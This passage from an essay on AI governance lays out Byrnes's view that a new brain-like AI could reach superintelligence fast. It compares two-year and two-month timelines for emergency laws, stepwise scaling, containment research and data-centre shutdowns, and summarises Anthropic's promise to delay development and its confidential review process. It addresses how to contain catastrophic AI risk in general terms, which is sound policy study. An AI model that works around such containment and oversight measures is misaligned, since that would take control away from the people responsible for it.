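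Anthropic still promises to delay development as necessary if it has or will soon have a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. A company that alone knew a much better method might meet both conditions, so the promise could apply well to a successor. But it doesn't cover an early prototype that is still far from the threshold, and it lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

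### Safety research before the discovery

Byrnes thinks researchers must work out how to control the new kind of AI, and how to test it in isolation, before it exists or while it is still obscure. He expects it to resemble the brain, so he studies brains now. If it comes from another line of research, some of that work may not apply, though research on systems that learn from rewards would probably still be useful.

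He doesn't expect the new AI to do this research for us. He thinks that by the time it could contribute much to safety, it could very easily invent superintelligence, because that would take only a little more work on known methods. Making superintelligence safe would require people to anticipate problems nobody had seen. Language models might help earlier, and they have improved a great deal since he wrote in 2025, but they can't run experiments on a system that nobody has built.

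### Two years or two months

Suppose specialists reproduce the first important result on January 1, 2030, and a superhuman version arrives two years later. By spring 2030, leading companies could confirm that the method scales, and a government team could repeat the small experiments. If the first public demonstration came that September, legislators who needed six months could pass a law by March 2031, leaving ten months to enforce it before the superhuman version arrived. A developer that spent two weeks on each training run and two weeks on tests could increase the scale fourfold five times in 20 weeks. Safety researchers could study working versions for most of the two years if developers gave them access.

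Suppose the superhuman version arrives on March 1, 2030, after only four two-week training runs. Even if legislators began on the first day, they would finish in July, four months too late. If the developer had promised to spend two weeks testing after each run, the four runs would take 16 weeks and the superhuman version would arrive around the end of April. That delay of about two months fits Byrnes's view that going slowly would gain months at best.

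| Preparation | If started at recognition, two years left | If started at recognition, two months left |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency law | Possible, with months left to enforce it | Too late |
| Stepwise scaling with four weeks per step | All five steps | Two steps, unless the developer agrees to wait |
| Safety research on the system itself | Up to two years | A few weeks |
| Inspection technology for a treaty, which takes one to two years | Possible if work starts almost at once | Too late |
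| Emergency shutdown of large data centers | Possible if governments can agree | Possible only if they have already agreed |
| Confidential warning to a government | Possible | Possible, if someone there is ready to act on it |

A public warning could shorten the time available to prepare. Byrnes argues that once people know how the new AI works, others will copy it and progress will become much faster. But if the developer keeps the method secret, outside researchers can't assess the danger or help reduce it. The developer could partly avoid this choice by arranging in advance to inform a small group of officials and independent testers in confidence.

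Anthropic already has a confidential review process, which it must use when it heavily redacts a risk report on a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Outside reviewers receive a nearly complete version within a week of the company's board receiving the report, and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. In the two-month case, this process could take more than half the available time.
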